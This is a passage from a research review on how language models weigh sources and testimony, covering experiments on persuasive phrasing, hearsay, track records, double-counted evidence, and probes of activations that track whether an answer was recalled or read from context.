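With the first format, many answers contained neither ending, and the usable share ranged from zero to 64.5%, the highest being for Google's Gemma-3-27B. Like people, Gemma-3-27B used -DI more often for trusted sources (98.5% of usable answers) than for less trusted ones (88.9%). Orbita-v0.1 shifted the other way, from 67.5% for trusted sources to 81.5% for less trusted ones. When the prompt asked for the past tense, Orbita's answers leaned in the human direction, but so few were usable that this could be chance. With the third format, eight of the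 ten models shifted in the human direction, but none of the shifts remained statistically significant after a correction for testing many models.

Karakaş and Şimşek conclude that there is a clear gap between people and models, but the gap looks smaller in their results for the third format. They scored a choice as correct if it was -DI for a trusted source or -mIş for a less trusted one. The best model, a Turkish version of Gemma-2-9B, got 58%, not far above chance, but the human answers also get 58% when scored the same way, leaving out the "other" column. The model's shift of 16 percentage points also matches the human shift. The human result is statistically significant largely because it rests on over 2,000 answers, compared with 200 for each model. The model does differ from people in its instability, since its shift fell to 7 points with the first format and 2 with the second.

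### Phrasings that persuade

A model may also accept or reject a claim because of its phrasing. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) replaced the right answer in each of 3,462 facts with a wrong one and phrased each false claim in 19 ways. They gave these claims to 18 open-weight models with between 1 and 30 billion parameters.

After giving a model a false claim such as "The capital of France is London", the researchers asked it whether Paris is the capital of France and, separately, whether London is. They counted the model as following the claim only if it answered no for Paris and yes for London, and as keeping to its own knowledge only if it answered yes for Paris and no for London. A model's context-following rate is C / (C + M), where C is the number of times it followed the claim and M is the number of times it kept to its own knowledge.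 The researchers counted only facts that the model got right without the false claim, and they dropped two models that knew too few of the facts.

They then ranked the 19 phrasings for each model and looked for those that ranked consistently high or low across the remaining 16.

| Effect on the models | Kind of phrasing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Followed more than average | Appeal to authority | According to the World Factbook, the capital is London |
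| Followed more than average | Command | Remember that the capital is London |
| Followed more than average | Talking to a child | Okay sweetie, so the capital is London |
| Followed less than average | Someone's belief | My brother believes the capital is London |
| Followed less than average | Weak certainty | The capital might be London |
| No consistent effect | Hearsay | I've heard that the capital is London |

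Formal language, emotional appeals and suppositions ("Suppose the capital is London") also raised the rate, while questions and counterfactuals lowered it.

Models favored the World Factbook over somebody's brother, as we would expect if they were weighing sources. But being told to remember something, or being called "sweetie", gives no evidence, so a good part of the persuasion came from phrasing alone. Agents that act on stored notes are also swayed by firm phrasing, whatever its source. The result for suppositions may not show persuasion, because a model that answers "yes" after "Suppose the capital is London" may only be accepting the premise for the sake of the question.

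All the claims in Du and colleagues' experiment were false, so a model that ignored every claim would have had a perfect score. The experiment therefore can't show whether an appeal to authority also makes models accept true claims they would otherwise have rejected. Larger Llama and Gemma models followed the false claims less often than smaller ones. This may be because they evaluate claims better, or only because they learned facts such as the capital of France more firmly.

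### "You learned" and "someone said"

Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, avoided this problem by using new information that doesn't contradict anything the model knows from training. The information came from a dataset in which each item describes a scene and makes a statement about it, and people had added one sentence that makes the statement more likely and one that makes it less likely. In Jhang's example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest that it has rained, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely.

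Jhang asked each model for the probability of the statement before and after giving the model the extra sentence. Jhang introduced this sentence with either "Here is something else you learned:" or "Someone said that", and kept everything else the same.

Suppose the model's first answer is p₀, its answer after the strengthening sentence is p₊, and its answer after the weakening one is p₋. The movement in the right direction is p₊ − p₀ in one case and p₀ − p₋ in the other. Jhang's measure, s, is the average of the two:

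s = ½[(p₊ − p₀) + (p₀ − p₋)] = ½(p₊ − p₋)

The first answer cancels out, so s is half the distance between the two later answers. With "you learned", OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol raised its probability by 25.9 points on average after a strengthening sentence and lowered it by 24.7 after a weakening one, so s was 25.3. With "someone said", the average rise was 23.3 points and the average fall was 16.5, so s was 19.9, which means the model discounted the anonymous report by about a fifth.

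Jhang tested 15 configurations, each a model and a way of running it. When the prompt said "you learned", all 15 moved in the right direction, by 16.1 to 28.9 points. In 13 of them, the movement was 2.0 to 8.9 points smaller when the prompt said "someone said" instead, a reduction of about a tenth to over a third. For the other two, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-4B, any difference was too small to establish.

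The table lists the seven configurations for which Jhang compared wrong-direction moves under both wordings. A wrong-direction move is one where the probability fell after a strengthening sentence or rose after a weakening one.

| Configuration | Movement with "you learned" | Reduction with "someone said" | Wrong-direction moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18.6 points | 2.0 points | 14.6% → 17.3% |
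| OLMo-2-7B | 20.0 | 4.8 | 16.3% → 22.1% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 25.3 | 5.4 | 9.2% → 11.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 0.9 | 16.3% → 19.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 3.1 | 7.9% → 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 26.6 | 4.1 | 6.2% → 9.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 28.3 | 4.1 | 5.0% → 7.9% |

Jhang takes the increase in wrong-direction moves to mean that models do more than discount hearsay. In one item about college football players, the weakening sentence claimed that the players were all ten years old. A Gemma 4 model had put the probability of the statement at 80%. The probability fell to 0% when the model "learned" the players' age, but rose to 100% when someone said it. If the model had ignored the rumour, the probability would have stayed near 80%.

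Chance probably explains some of the other cases. Each probability came from a separate call, and models often give slightly different numbers when asked the same thing twice. If hearsay makes the real movement smaller, this random variation will make more answers move in the wrong direction, even if the model reads the sentence correctly every time. With "you learned", 45% to 77% of the wrong-direction moves were 10 points or less, depending on the configuration.

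Nobody knows how large the discount should be. Most real testimony falls between "you learned", which presents the sentence as true, and "someone said", which gives no reason to believe it. A named engineer, for example, deserves less of a discount than "someone". Jhang does not claim that the models moved too much or too little.

In another part of the experiment, the models gave five weighted estimates for each statement instead of one. In the five configurations that ran inside agent software, the estimates were 6% to 11% further apart after "someone said" than after "you learned", as we would expect if the models were less sure. The difference was clear in four of those configurations. For Qwen3-8B, which ran without agent software, the estimates were 13% closer together after "someone said".

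### Recognising the better source

In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) built 500 scenarios in which the sources have track records, unlike an anonymous "someone". In a typical scenario, one observer reports that a reference binder is in the upper cabinet, and another reports that it is in the lower one. Trusted checks had confirmed seven of one observer's last eight reports but only four of the other's, which is no better than chance when there are two possible answers.

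The researchers asked which observer had the better record and, in a separate session, which location the evidence supported better. Then they swapped the records and left the reports alone. If A and B are the two locations, the effect of the swap is

Δ = P(model chooses B | B's observer has the better record) − P(model chooses B | A's observer has the better record)

The effect is 100 points for a model that always sides with the better observer and 0 for a model whose choices don't depend on the records. The two questions test whether a model reports a source correctly and how it weighs that source.

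Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models. The table lists eight that could nearly always say whose record was better and shows the effect of changing which report came first in the prompt. The figures come from the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios.

| Model | Recognised the better source | Effect of swapping records | Effect of report order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | 100% | 100.0 points | 0.2 points |
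| Kimi-K2.6 (Moonshot) | 100% | 88.3 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 100% | 73.0 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 98.8% | 33.0 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 100% | 6.3 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B (Alibaba) | 99.7% | 4.0 | 28.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (Alibaba) | 99.2% | 0.7 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (Alibaba) | 99.5% | 0.0 | 8.2 |

GPT-6 Sol followed the better observer's report every time. Qwen3.8-27B identified the better observer almost as reliably, but swapping the records had no effect on its choices. Qwen3.5-27B changed its choice in fewer than 1% of scenarios when the records changed. Moving a report from first to second place made it 44 percentage points more likely to choose the location in that report.

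A small effect isn't necessarily a mistake. Each scenario also included an older trusted record of where the binder had been, and the observers' current evidence only partly identified the binder, so a cautious model could reasonably give both reports little weight. Zhang and colleagues therefore didn't mark either choice as correct. This justification is weaker for Qwen3.5-27B than for Qwen3.8-27B, because Qwen3.5-27B responded more to the order of the two reports, which isn't evidence of where the binder is.

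The near-perfect recognition scores also overstate how well some models read the records. When the two observers had equal records, Qwen3.5-27B never answered that they were equal, whereas GPT-6 Sol recognised this 99% of the time. When asked for each observer's exact number of correct reports, Qwen3.5-27B got both numbers right only 54.5% of the time.

The comparison between vendors is also weakened because the researchers ran the Qwen models with reasoning mode off, but ran the commercial models with each provider's settings. Part of the difference between GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B may therefore come from whether the model could reason before it chose. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because GPT-5.4 also ran with its provider's settings and showed an effect of only 6.3 points.

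The differences mattered much less when the prompt included a trusted check of the binder's location at the time in question, since an agent that can check directly doesn't need to decide which observer to believe. With that check, all eight models in the table gave the correct location at least 96% of the time.

### Counting one observation twice

An agent that can't check a claim may trust it more when two sources agree. Suppose the engineer's message and a page on the company wiki both say the old server is unused. The wiki page adds evidence if whoever wrote it had looked at the server, but not if they copied the claim from the engineer's message.

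Suppose the agent starts at even odds, and each observation is four times as likely if the server is unused as if it is in use. That ratio is realistic for a good source. If a source has been right in seven of eight reports, a common way to estimate its accuracy from such a short record is to add one success and one failure, which gives eight out of ten, or odds of 4 to 1.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, multiplies the odds by four for each independent observation:

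- Two independent observations: 1 × 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or a probability of 16/17 ≈ 94%
- One observation relayed twice: 1 × 4 = 4 to 1, or a probability of 4/5 = 80%

An agent that mistakes the second case for the first estimates its chance of being wrong at 6% when it is really 20%. The error grows quickly with more copies. If an agent treated five pages that repeat a single observation, like those Jiao and colleagues gave to research agents, as independent, it would calculate odds of 1,024 to 1, or a 99.9% chance of being right, when the correct figure is still 80%.

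If messengers sometimes garble what they pass on, a second copy can help confirm that the first is accurate. It can't justify more than 80% confidence, though, since even a perfect copy is only as reliable as the original observation.

In the scenarios by Zhang and colleagues, messengers always pass on records faithfully, so extra copies should have no effect. The researchers first repeated one report, then had a second messenger deliver the same observation, and finally replaced that observation with an independent one. The table shows how many percentage points each step added to the model's preference.

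| Model | Same report repeated | Second messenger, same observation | Independent observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −7.0 | 8.3 | 20.0 |

GPT-5.4 came closest to the ideal, hardly responding to copies but responding strongly to new evidence. In Claude Opus 4.7, the two kinds of copy together added 27 points, as much as the independent observation added afterwards, which is clear double counting. Newer Claude models may behave differently. GPT-6 Sol, oddly, moved away from a claim when the same report appeared twice.

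These results barely match those for track records. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B responded strongly to independence but hardly changed their choices when the observers swapped track records. A model can therefore be good at one part of judging sources and poor at another.

The same model's score can also vary between tests. Elsewhere in the benchmark, Zhang and colleagues varied independence together with track record and the quality of the evidence, and independence had an effect of only 0.7 points on GPT-6 Sol's choices. This is probably because track records moved its choices by 94 points, which left little room for other factors to change them. For GPT-5.4, which gave track records much less weight, the effect of independence was 70.2 points.

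### What changes when the prompt restates the evidence

Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B had already been given all the facts about the sources, so Zhang and colleagues tried to make them use those facts by adding text just before the final question. The added text contained no new evidence. The results for the two larger models on all 500 scenarios were as follows.

| Text added before the question | Track records, Qwen3.5-27B | Independence, Qwen3.5-27B | Track records, Qwen3.6-27B | Independence, Qwen3.6-27B |
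|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 59.4 | 4.6 | 28.6 |
| Irrelevant text | 0.2 | 65.6 | 0.8 | 42.6 |
| Facts about the sources, in prose | 25.6 | 44.8 | 13.6 | 14.8 |
| The same facts, as a structured record | 25.2 | 54.2 | 17.8 | 25.4 |
| Structured record and a rule | 64.4 | 73.4 | 65.0 | 44.8 |

Restating the facts in prose led models to give much more weight to track records but less to independence. Arranging the same facts by source restored most of the weight given to independence and made no clear difference to the weight given to track records. The largest gains came from the rule that the model should consider each source's reliability, the quality of the evidence and when events happened, and should not count repeats of one observation as extra support.

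The smaller Qwen3.5-9B's response to track records never exceeded 0.6 points, whatever the researchers added. But adding the rule raised its response to independence from 36.2 points with the structured record alone to 58.2. Zhang and colleagues didn't test any of these additions on Qwen3.8-27B, the model with the widest gap between recognising a source and using it.

Some of the changes had nothing to do with the sources. In Qwen3.5-27B, irrelevant text alone cut the effect of report order from 41.8 points to 16.0. The rule also succeeded partly because the models followed its instruction about which factors to use. But it doesn't specify how much weight to give those factors or which answer to choose, so the models still had to apply it to each scenario.

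### The same answer with different evidence behind it

An agent can give the right answer now and still respond badly to the next piece of evidence. Suppose one coin has landed heads once in two tosses, and another has landed heads 20 times in 40. Someone who starts with no opinion about the coins estimates the chance of heads as

p = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

where k is the number of heads in n tosses. This gives 50% for both coins. After one more head, the first estimate rises to 60% and the second only to 51%. The same thing should happen with claims about a server. An agent that has one person's word for something should change its mind more easily than an agent that has checked 40 times.

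Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call the current estimate the content of a belief, and the number of new observations it is worth its weight. They tested nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. To find the weight, they gave a model some earlier evidence about a coin, added m new tosses, and fitted its final estimate to

p = c + aπ + Sκ

Here π is the share of heads in the earlier evidence and κ is the share in the new tosses. The fitted number a measures how much the old evidence still counts, and S measures how much the new evidence counts. The weight of the old evidence, in tosses, is then w = m × a/S, where m is the number of new tosses. If 16 new tosses count a quarter as much as the old evidence, the old evidence counts as much as 64 new tosses.

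The researchers presented 64 coin tosses either as a record of every result in order or as a summary giving the number of heads and tails. Both contain the same evidence about the coin, so a model should count either one as 64 tosses. They then picked cases in which the record and the summary had led a model to almost the same estimate, and added the same 16 tosses to both. In four of the six models they tested this way, the estimate based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the record. In Qwen3.8-27B, the estimate based on the record moved 2.5 times as far as the one based on the summary. Only Qwen3-32B revised both by the same amount.

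Li and colleagues asked models either for the chance of heads on the next toss or for the expected number of heads in the next hundred. The models should have applied the same weight in both cases, but several didn't.

| Model | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss | Record, next hundred | Summary, next hundred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 53 | 42 | 24 | 128 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 28 | 107 | 38 | 151 |
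| Qwen3-235B | 28 | 32 | 34 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 27 | 25 | 20 | 9 |

Every number in this table should be 64. The nine models gave the record the weight of between 20 and 53 tosses, and the summary the weight of between 9 and 151. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest.

Li and colleagues also tested testimony by telling the models that a source had reported a certain chance of heads and had been accurate 95% or 55% of the time in the past. A simple approach is to assume that the source is either right or knows nothing. If it reports a 75% chance of heads, the estimate should be about 74% for the more reliable source (0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.5) and 64% for the less reliable one. If new tosses contradict the report, the model should drop it. Of the six models in this test, only Qwen3-32B both discounted the report at the start and dropped it after contradictory evidence.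 After 16 new tosses, Llama-3.1-8B kept following the report when asked about the next hundred tosses, but revised it when asked about the next one.

Li and colleagues propose that the models work out an estimate again from the text each time they answer, rather than keeping a running count of the evidence. The weight they give the evidence would then depend on how the text presents it and what the question asks. In another experiment that supports this, the researchers altered the internal activations of two 8-billion-parameter models so that they gave the estimate a different record would have produced. Sixteen new tosses removed most of the change, but an unrelated passage of the same length did not. The models had no text from which to work out the altered estimate again. Qwen3.8-27B kept such a change about as well as a real record, so the explanation may not fit every kind of model.

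Reasoning before answering largely solved the problem. Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-122B wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. The 64 tosses then counted as 58 to 67 tosses in either form. If a model miscounted, it answered from the wrong total.

Among commercial models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon gave a weight close to 64 to both the record of coin tosses and someone's summary count of them. GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 55% to 73% of the weight it gave the record, even though it had sided with the better observer in every binder scenario.

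## What the network retains about where an answer came from

A model that ignores a claim's source may have lost track of it, or may still have the information and not use it. Researchers can't tell which from the model's answers, so they also study its activations, the numbers its network computes as it reads and writes. In several models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the activations contain information about whether an answer came from the context or from training. When researchers ask such a model for its source, its reply depends on information that formed while it was processing the question, rather than on rereading the document. Nobody appears to have used this method to test whether a network distinguishes what an agent saw from what it was told.

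### How a probe works

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the network represents each token as a long list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. To train a probe, researchers collect these lists for thousands of answers whose source they already know, then fit a small classifier to them. The simplest kind, a logistic probe, calculates

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

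Here h is the list of activations, w is a list with one weight for each activation, and b is a constant. The product w · h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. σ then turns the total, including b, into p, the probability that the model recalled its answer. A total of 0 gives 50%, and a total of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts w and b, but not the language model, until p is high for recalled answers and low for answers read from the context. Researchers then test the probe on answers that weren't in its training data.

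A probe this simple can compute little on its own, so if it succeeds, the activations already contained the information in an easily readable form. But the text itself may also reveal whether an answer was recalled or read from the context. If the recalled answers in a dataset mostly concern countries, and the answers read from the context mostly concern obscure villages, a probe could score well just by detecting the topic. A classifier that sees only the text could do the same, so a probe's score means little unless it is compared with that classifier's score, called a text-only baseline.

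The strength of that text-only baseline affects how impressive a probe looks. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe on a model's activations predicted whether its eventual answer would be correct with an AUC of 0.758. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5.) A classifier using surface features of the text scored only 0.515, but one using word frequencies scored 0.641. When the comparison also included a fine-tuned language model, the activ
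ation probe did not outperform every text-only classifier across different questions.

Other checks deal with flaws in the probe. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) describes training the probe on random labels, since one that still scores well must be learning something other than the intended property. *Why2Speak* (2026) warns against trying every layer on the test data and reporting the best one. Even a sound probe can fail in use. In *Latent Undertow* (2026), ordinary typos broke probes that read a single token, but reading a few tokens later largely fixed them.

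None of these checks shows that the model uses the information. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) points out that a network may carry information about a rhyme at the end of a line of verse without any later computation using it. To test for use, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes. In activation patching, for example, they copy activations from one run of the model into another.

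In *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026) gave models a picture with a caption that didn't match it, then asked what was in the picture or the caption. A linear probe distinguished picture tokens from caption tokens perfectly, even before the main network had processed them. Yet when the researchers removed or swapped the markers that labelled the two inputs, accuracy on the caption fell to around chance in three of the best models. The information that a token was text remained available, but it didn't enable the models to identify which text was the caption.

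### Telling recall from reading

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, applied probes to the answers that four models, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, gave about facts the prompt contradicted. The researchers first had each model complete a fact, such as who owns Goodreads, and treated its answer as what it had learned, whether or not it was true. Then they gave the model a false statement to which it assigned a very low probability, and asked again. Phi-1.5 still answered Amazon after the prompt stated that Microsoft owns Goodreads, so they labelled that answer as recalled. When the prompt stated that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has its headquarters in Lyon, Llama-3-8B answered Lyon, and they labelled that answer as coming from the context. They discarded answers that matched neither source.

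The probe was trained on some kinds of fact and tested on others, with equal numbers of both labels, so guessing would score 50%. The best result was 87%, for Pythia-1.4B. Control probes trained on the first token of each prompt, which comes before the contradiction, scored about 50%, as expected.

Every example contains a contradiction, so a probe trained on them may learn to predict which side of a conflict wins rather than where an answer came from. Agents often encounter claims that agree with their training. If the engineer writes that the new database version supports a feature, and the model learned the same thing in training, there is no conflict for the probe to detect. Tighidet and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that they found only a correlation.

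Part of the probe's score may also come from detecting how familiar the subject is, because in their data models were more likely to keep to what they had learned when the subject was common in a large collection of training text. The first-token control wouldn't reveal this, because the first token of a subject like "The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention" is just "The", which doesn't indicate how familiar the subject is.

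Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, removed the conflict by giving a model only one usable source at a time. They built a dataset called AttriWiki from 20,000 Wikipedia pages, with a separate version for each model they tested:

1. Software finds names in a passage, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini selects up to three of them. A passage on the Battle of Evesham might yield King Henry III.
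2. The model gets three prompts that should lead it to produce the name from memory. One is a plain question, one is a dialogue, and one is a text that breaks off just before the name. A single correct reply counts as knowing it.
3. If the model knows the name, GPT-4o-mini deletes every mention of it from the passage, so the model has to recall it. If the model doesn't know the name, it stays in the passage and the model has to read it there. GPT-4o-mini then deletes a different name, so that deletions don't give the label away.
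4. The passage ends with an unfinished sentence that calls for the name, and the researchers record the activations as the model completes it.

This produced between 24,000 and 27,000 examples per model. The simplest probe used only the network's last layer. The others used a weighted average of all the layers,

h̄ = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + α_L h_L

where the weights α add up to 1 and the probe learns them along with w and b. The table gives macro-F1 scores, which average a classifier's performance on the two labels so that it can't do well by always choosing the more common one. A perfect score is 1.

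| Classifier | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only, word frequencies | 0.652 | 0.660 | 0.675 |
| Text only, language model embeddings | 0.663 | 0.667 | 0.648 |
| Probe on last layer, first token of the answer | 0.841 | 0.844 | 0.835 |
| Probe on all layers, first token of the answer | 0.919 | 0.922 | 0.912 |
| Probe on all layers, last token of the name | 0.948 | 0.958 | 0.935 |
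| Small neural network, last token of the name | 0.955 | 0.961 | 0.949 |

The text alone contains some evidence of where an answer came from, since words such as "born in" are more common in passages that contain the answer, but the activations contain far more. The probe also did better than the one by Tighidet and colleagues on the kind of contradicted facts they used, scoring 0.771 against 0.640 for Llama-3.1-8B, even though it had trained on no contradictions. Its main weakness was company facts, such as who makes a product, which AttriWiki hardly covers. For Qwen2.5-7B, it did worse on these than the older probe.

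Without further training, the probe was 92% to over 99% accurate on two other datasets. But a probe that only detected whether there was a passage would have done just as well, because one dataset consisted of questions with no passage and the other of questions whose answers the model had to find in a passage. Brink and colleagues tested this shortcut and some others.

| What the model had | Result |
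|---|---|
| A fact it knew and an irrelevant passage | Probe attributed 92% of answers to memory |
| A fact it knew and a passage that also gave it | Probe attributed 87% of answers to the passage |
| A fact it knew and an unrelated passage containing the same words as the answer | Probe was 72% accurate |

The tests with irrelevant passages and with facts available from both sources show that the probe does more than detect whether a passage is present or whether the model knows a fact. But it might still be detecting whether the answer repeats text from the passage. In AttriWiki, the answer appears in the passage only when the model had to read it there, so searching the passage for the answer would sort nearly every example. The text-only classifiers couldn't do this because they saw the passage without the answer. Repetition would also explain the results in the top two rows of the table.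 Only the decoy passages in the last row separate repetition from source. On those, the probe's accuracy fell to 72%, and the small neural network's fell to 54%, little better than guessing.

Some of those apparent errors may be correct, because a model that sees the right name in an unrelated passage may actually copy it. Still, the scores of up to 0.96 probably overstate how well the network separates recall from reading. The 72% is a fairer guide, though it comes from one model, Llama-3.1-8B.

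Brink and colleagues also used the probe to study mistakes. They gave models irrelevant passages with questions the models could answer from memory, and useful passages with questions they couldn't. When a model needed to answer from memory but the probe indicated that it had used the irrelevant passage, it was up to about 70% more likely to be wrong. When it needed the passage but the probe indicated that it had used memory, it was about 30% more likely to be wrong. These are correlations, and a model may use an irrelevant passage because it is already unsure of the fact. Models also made many mistakes when they used the right source, so a probe like this can't serve as a general error detector.

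### Whether the model has met the document before

An agent may be given a document that it already read in training. If it then writes something that agrees with the document, nobody can tell from the output which of the two it relied on. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, tried to find an internal sign of this situation. They ran each model with and without a passage and measured how far the activations moved in a chosen direction v at each layer:

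shift = (h_with − h_without) · v

A classifier was then trained on these shifts to predict whether the passage had been in the model's training data. Its AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95 across nine Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Methods based only on how predictable the text is reached 0.55 to 0.60.

Yu and colleagues say that this doesn't identify the source of any particular answer. A model that has seen a passage before may be able to recall the answer, but it can still read it from the passage, just as a person can look up a phone number they already know. The shifts show at most that prior exposure has a lasting effect on the model.

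The classifier may have picked up how old a passage's subject is rather than whether the model had seen the passage in training. The "training" passages came from copies of Wikipedia made before March 2017, and the "new" ones from after February 2018. All nine models date from 2024, so their training data probably included both. Comparing passages on similar topics changed the AUC by less than 0.06, which makes a simple topic effect unlikely but doesn't remove the difference in dates. On another set of Wikipedia passages, the method did no better than chance. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the two groups of passages having different origins, but that would normally make them easier to tell apart.

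### How a model answers when asked for its source

In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) went beyond probes and changed a model's activations. They had the model answer a question with a document in its context, altered the activations it had stored, and then asked it where the answer had come from.

What they altered was the key-value cache. When a model processes a token, each layer computes two lists of numbers for it, a key and a value. Each later token has a list of its own, called a query, which the network compares with the keys of the tokens before it. The better a key matches, the more of that token's value the later token takes in:

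output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ, where aᵢ is proportional to e^(q · kᵢ / √d)

Here q is the query, kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of token i, d is the length of a key, and the weights a add up to 1. Software keeps the keys and values in a cache so that the network doesn't have to recompute them for every new word. Each token's entry reflects the text before it. The word "France" in a question has different values after a document about Paris than after one about snow, so two runs with the same question and answer can have different caches.

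The researchers used 155 facts on topics such as capitals and authors, with one-sentence documents of equal length. They tested OLMo-3-7B, OLMo-3.1-32B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, with Qwen's reasoning mode off. They told the models to follow a relevant document even if it contradicted what they knew.

| Document | Answer | Source the model reports |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris | Paris | The document |
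| The capital of France is Tokyo | Tokyo | The document |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa | Paris | Its own knowledge |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills | Paris | Its own knowledge |

A model could produce these reports by rereading the document when asked for the source. It could instead look at its answer and judge whether it would have produced it without the document. Or it could use a trace that formed in the cache while it processed the original question and wrote the answer.

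Afendulev and colleagues tested whether models reread a document to report where an answer came from. After a model answered "Tokyo" from a document, they deleted the document's cache entries or replaced them with those of a document about Canada, leaving the entries for the question and answer unchanged. None of the four models changed its report in any run, although all could quote the replacement document. Inserting a document that said "Paris" after a model had answered "Paris" from memory also made no difference. In a repeat of the experiment with Wikipedia paragraphs, models still named the document as their source in at least 98% of cases after it was removed.

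The researchers then took two runs with the same question and the same answer, "Paris", but different documents. They copied the cache entries for the question and answer from one run into the other and left the document in place. Every report then matched the run that the entries came from, in all four models and in both directions. For example, a model with a helpful document in its context reported that it had answered from its own knowledge. With Wikipedia paragraphs, 97% to 100% of reports matched the run that the entries came from. Copying entries between runs with the same kind of document changed nothing. Since the answer was always "Paris", the models can't have relied only on judging whether they would have known it.

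To find what in the cache mattered, they averaged the difference between the values after a supporting document and after an irrelevant one:

d = average of (V_supporting − V_irrelevant)

They calculated d separately for each layer, and for the question and the answer. They then added αd to the stored values to push a report towards "document", or subtracted it to push the report towards "knowledge". They tested this only on the two smaller models, using kinds of fact that they hadn't used to calculate d. With α = 3, it changed 98.9% to 100% of reports, while random changes of the same size changed at most 1.1%. With α = 1, the size of the natural difference, it changed between 0% and 43%, so changing most reports by steering values alone took a push larger than the natural difference.

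In a further test, the researchers calculated a similar direction for the keys and copied only the parts of the keys and values that lay along these directions, without exaggerating them. This changed 98% of reports in OLMo-3-7B and all of them in Qwen3-8B. Copying everything except those parts changed 1% of reports in OLMo-3-7B and none in Qwen3-8B. The directions therefore account for almost the whole effect of the transplant in these two models.

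The same value directions also influenced the answers. They were applied with α = 2 while the models processed the question and answered. When the models were instructed to use the document, the directions made OLMo-3-7B switch from the document's answer to its own in 71% of cases and Qwen3-8B in 51%. When the models were instructed to prefer their own knowledge, pushing the other way made them switch to the document's answer in 85% and 73% of cases, respectively. Random changes were much less effective, although they moved OLMo-3-7B to the document's answer 24% of the time.

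*What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) also found activations that matter more for following documents than for recalling facts. Scrambling one part of the activations in Qwen3-8B made the model follow documents much less often but left its recall largely intact. Scrambling a different part in the same layers damaged both abilities.

### What the trace may record

The trace could record that the model used the document, or only that a relevant document was available. When a model reads that the capital of France is Paris and answers "Paris", it may have recalled the answer and ignored the document, but it still reports the document as its source. Afendulev and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities by keeping the document fixed and changing the instruction about whether to trust it. A direction calculated from the difference between these conditions also changed the model's reports,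 but the answers differed along with the instructions, so the researchers consider the question open.

One result fits the simpler reading, that the trace records what was available. In three of the four models, copying only the question's entries changed 75% to 100% of reports when the two runs had the same answer, while copying only the answer's entries changed at most 3%. Most of the trace was apparently in place before the model began its answer, though the model might already have selected a source by then.

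The experiment doesn't show how often source reports are correct, because the researchers kept only runs in which the model gave both the expected answer and the expected report. Those made up at least 92% of runs in most conditions and about 81% for OLMo-3-7B with irrelevant documents. The researchers worded the source question only one way. They also switched off reasoning in the Qwen models, and a model that reasons before replying might well check the document.

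The result conflicts with Li and colleagues' proposal that models hold an answer without its evidence and go back to the text for the rest. In one of their tests, Llama-3.1-8B processed 64 coin tosses, and the researchers then hid the first 48 from everything after the 64th. Although the network had processed the last 16 with the first 48 in view, its estimate lost about two thirds of its content and even more of its weight. In Qwen3.8-27B, copying the activations from the end of a long record into a short one also failed to give the short record the weight of the long one.

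Both accounts may be right, because a network could retain whether a document supplied its answer without retaining how much evidence the document contained. Another difference is that the capital-city models processed the question while the document was still available, whereas Llama-3.1-8B processed the question only after the researchers had hidden the tosses.

Agent software often removes old documents to save space. Afendulev and colleagues also removed the document, but they kept the cache that the model had built with it. If an agent's software deletes a document and then has the model process the shortened text from the beginning, the model builds a new cache without the document and the old trace is lost. The model may well then report its own knowledge as the source of something it read. A handover note has the same problem, since it passes on text without the cache.

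### Seen, told, inferred and assumed

These text studies all classify answers as either recalled from training or taken from the context. For the agent moving a database, the context includes the backup log, the engineer's message and any conclusions the agent has written down. A probe with a perfect score on AttriWiki could show the agent's owner that the claim about the old server didn't come from training, but not that it rests on one person's word.

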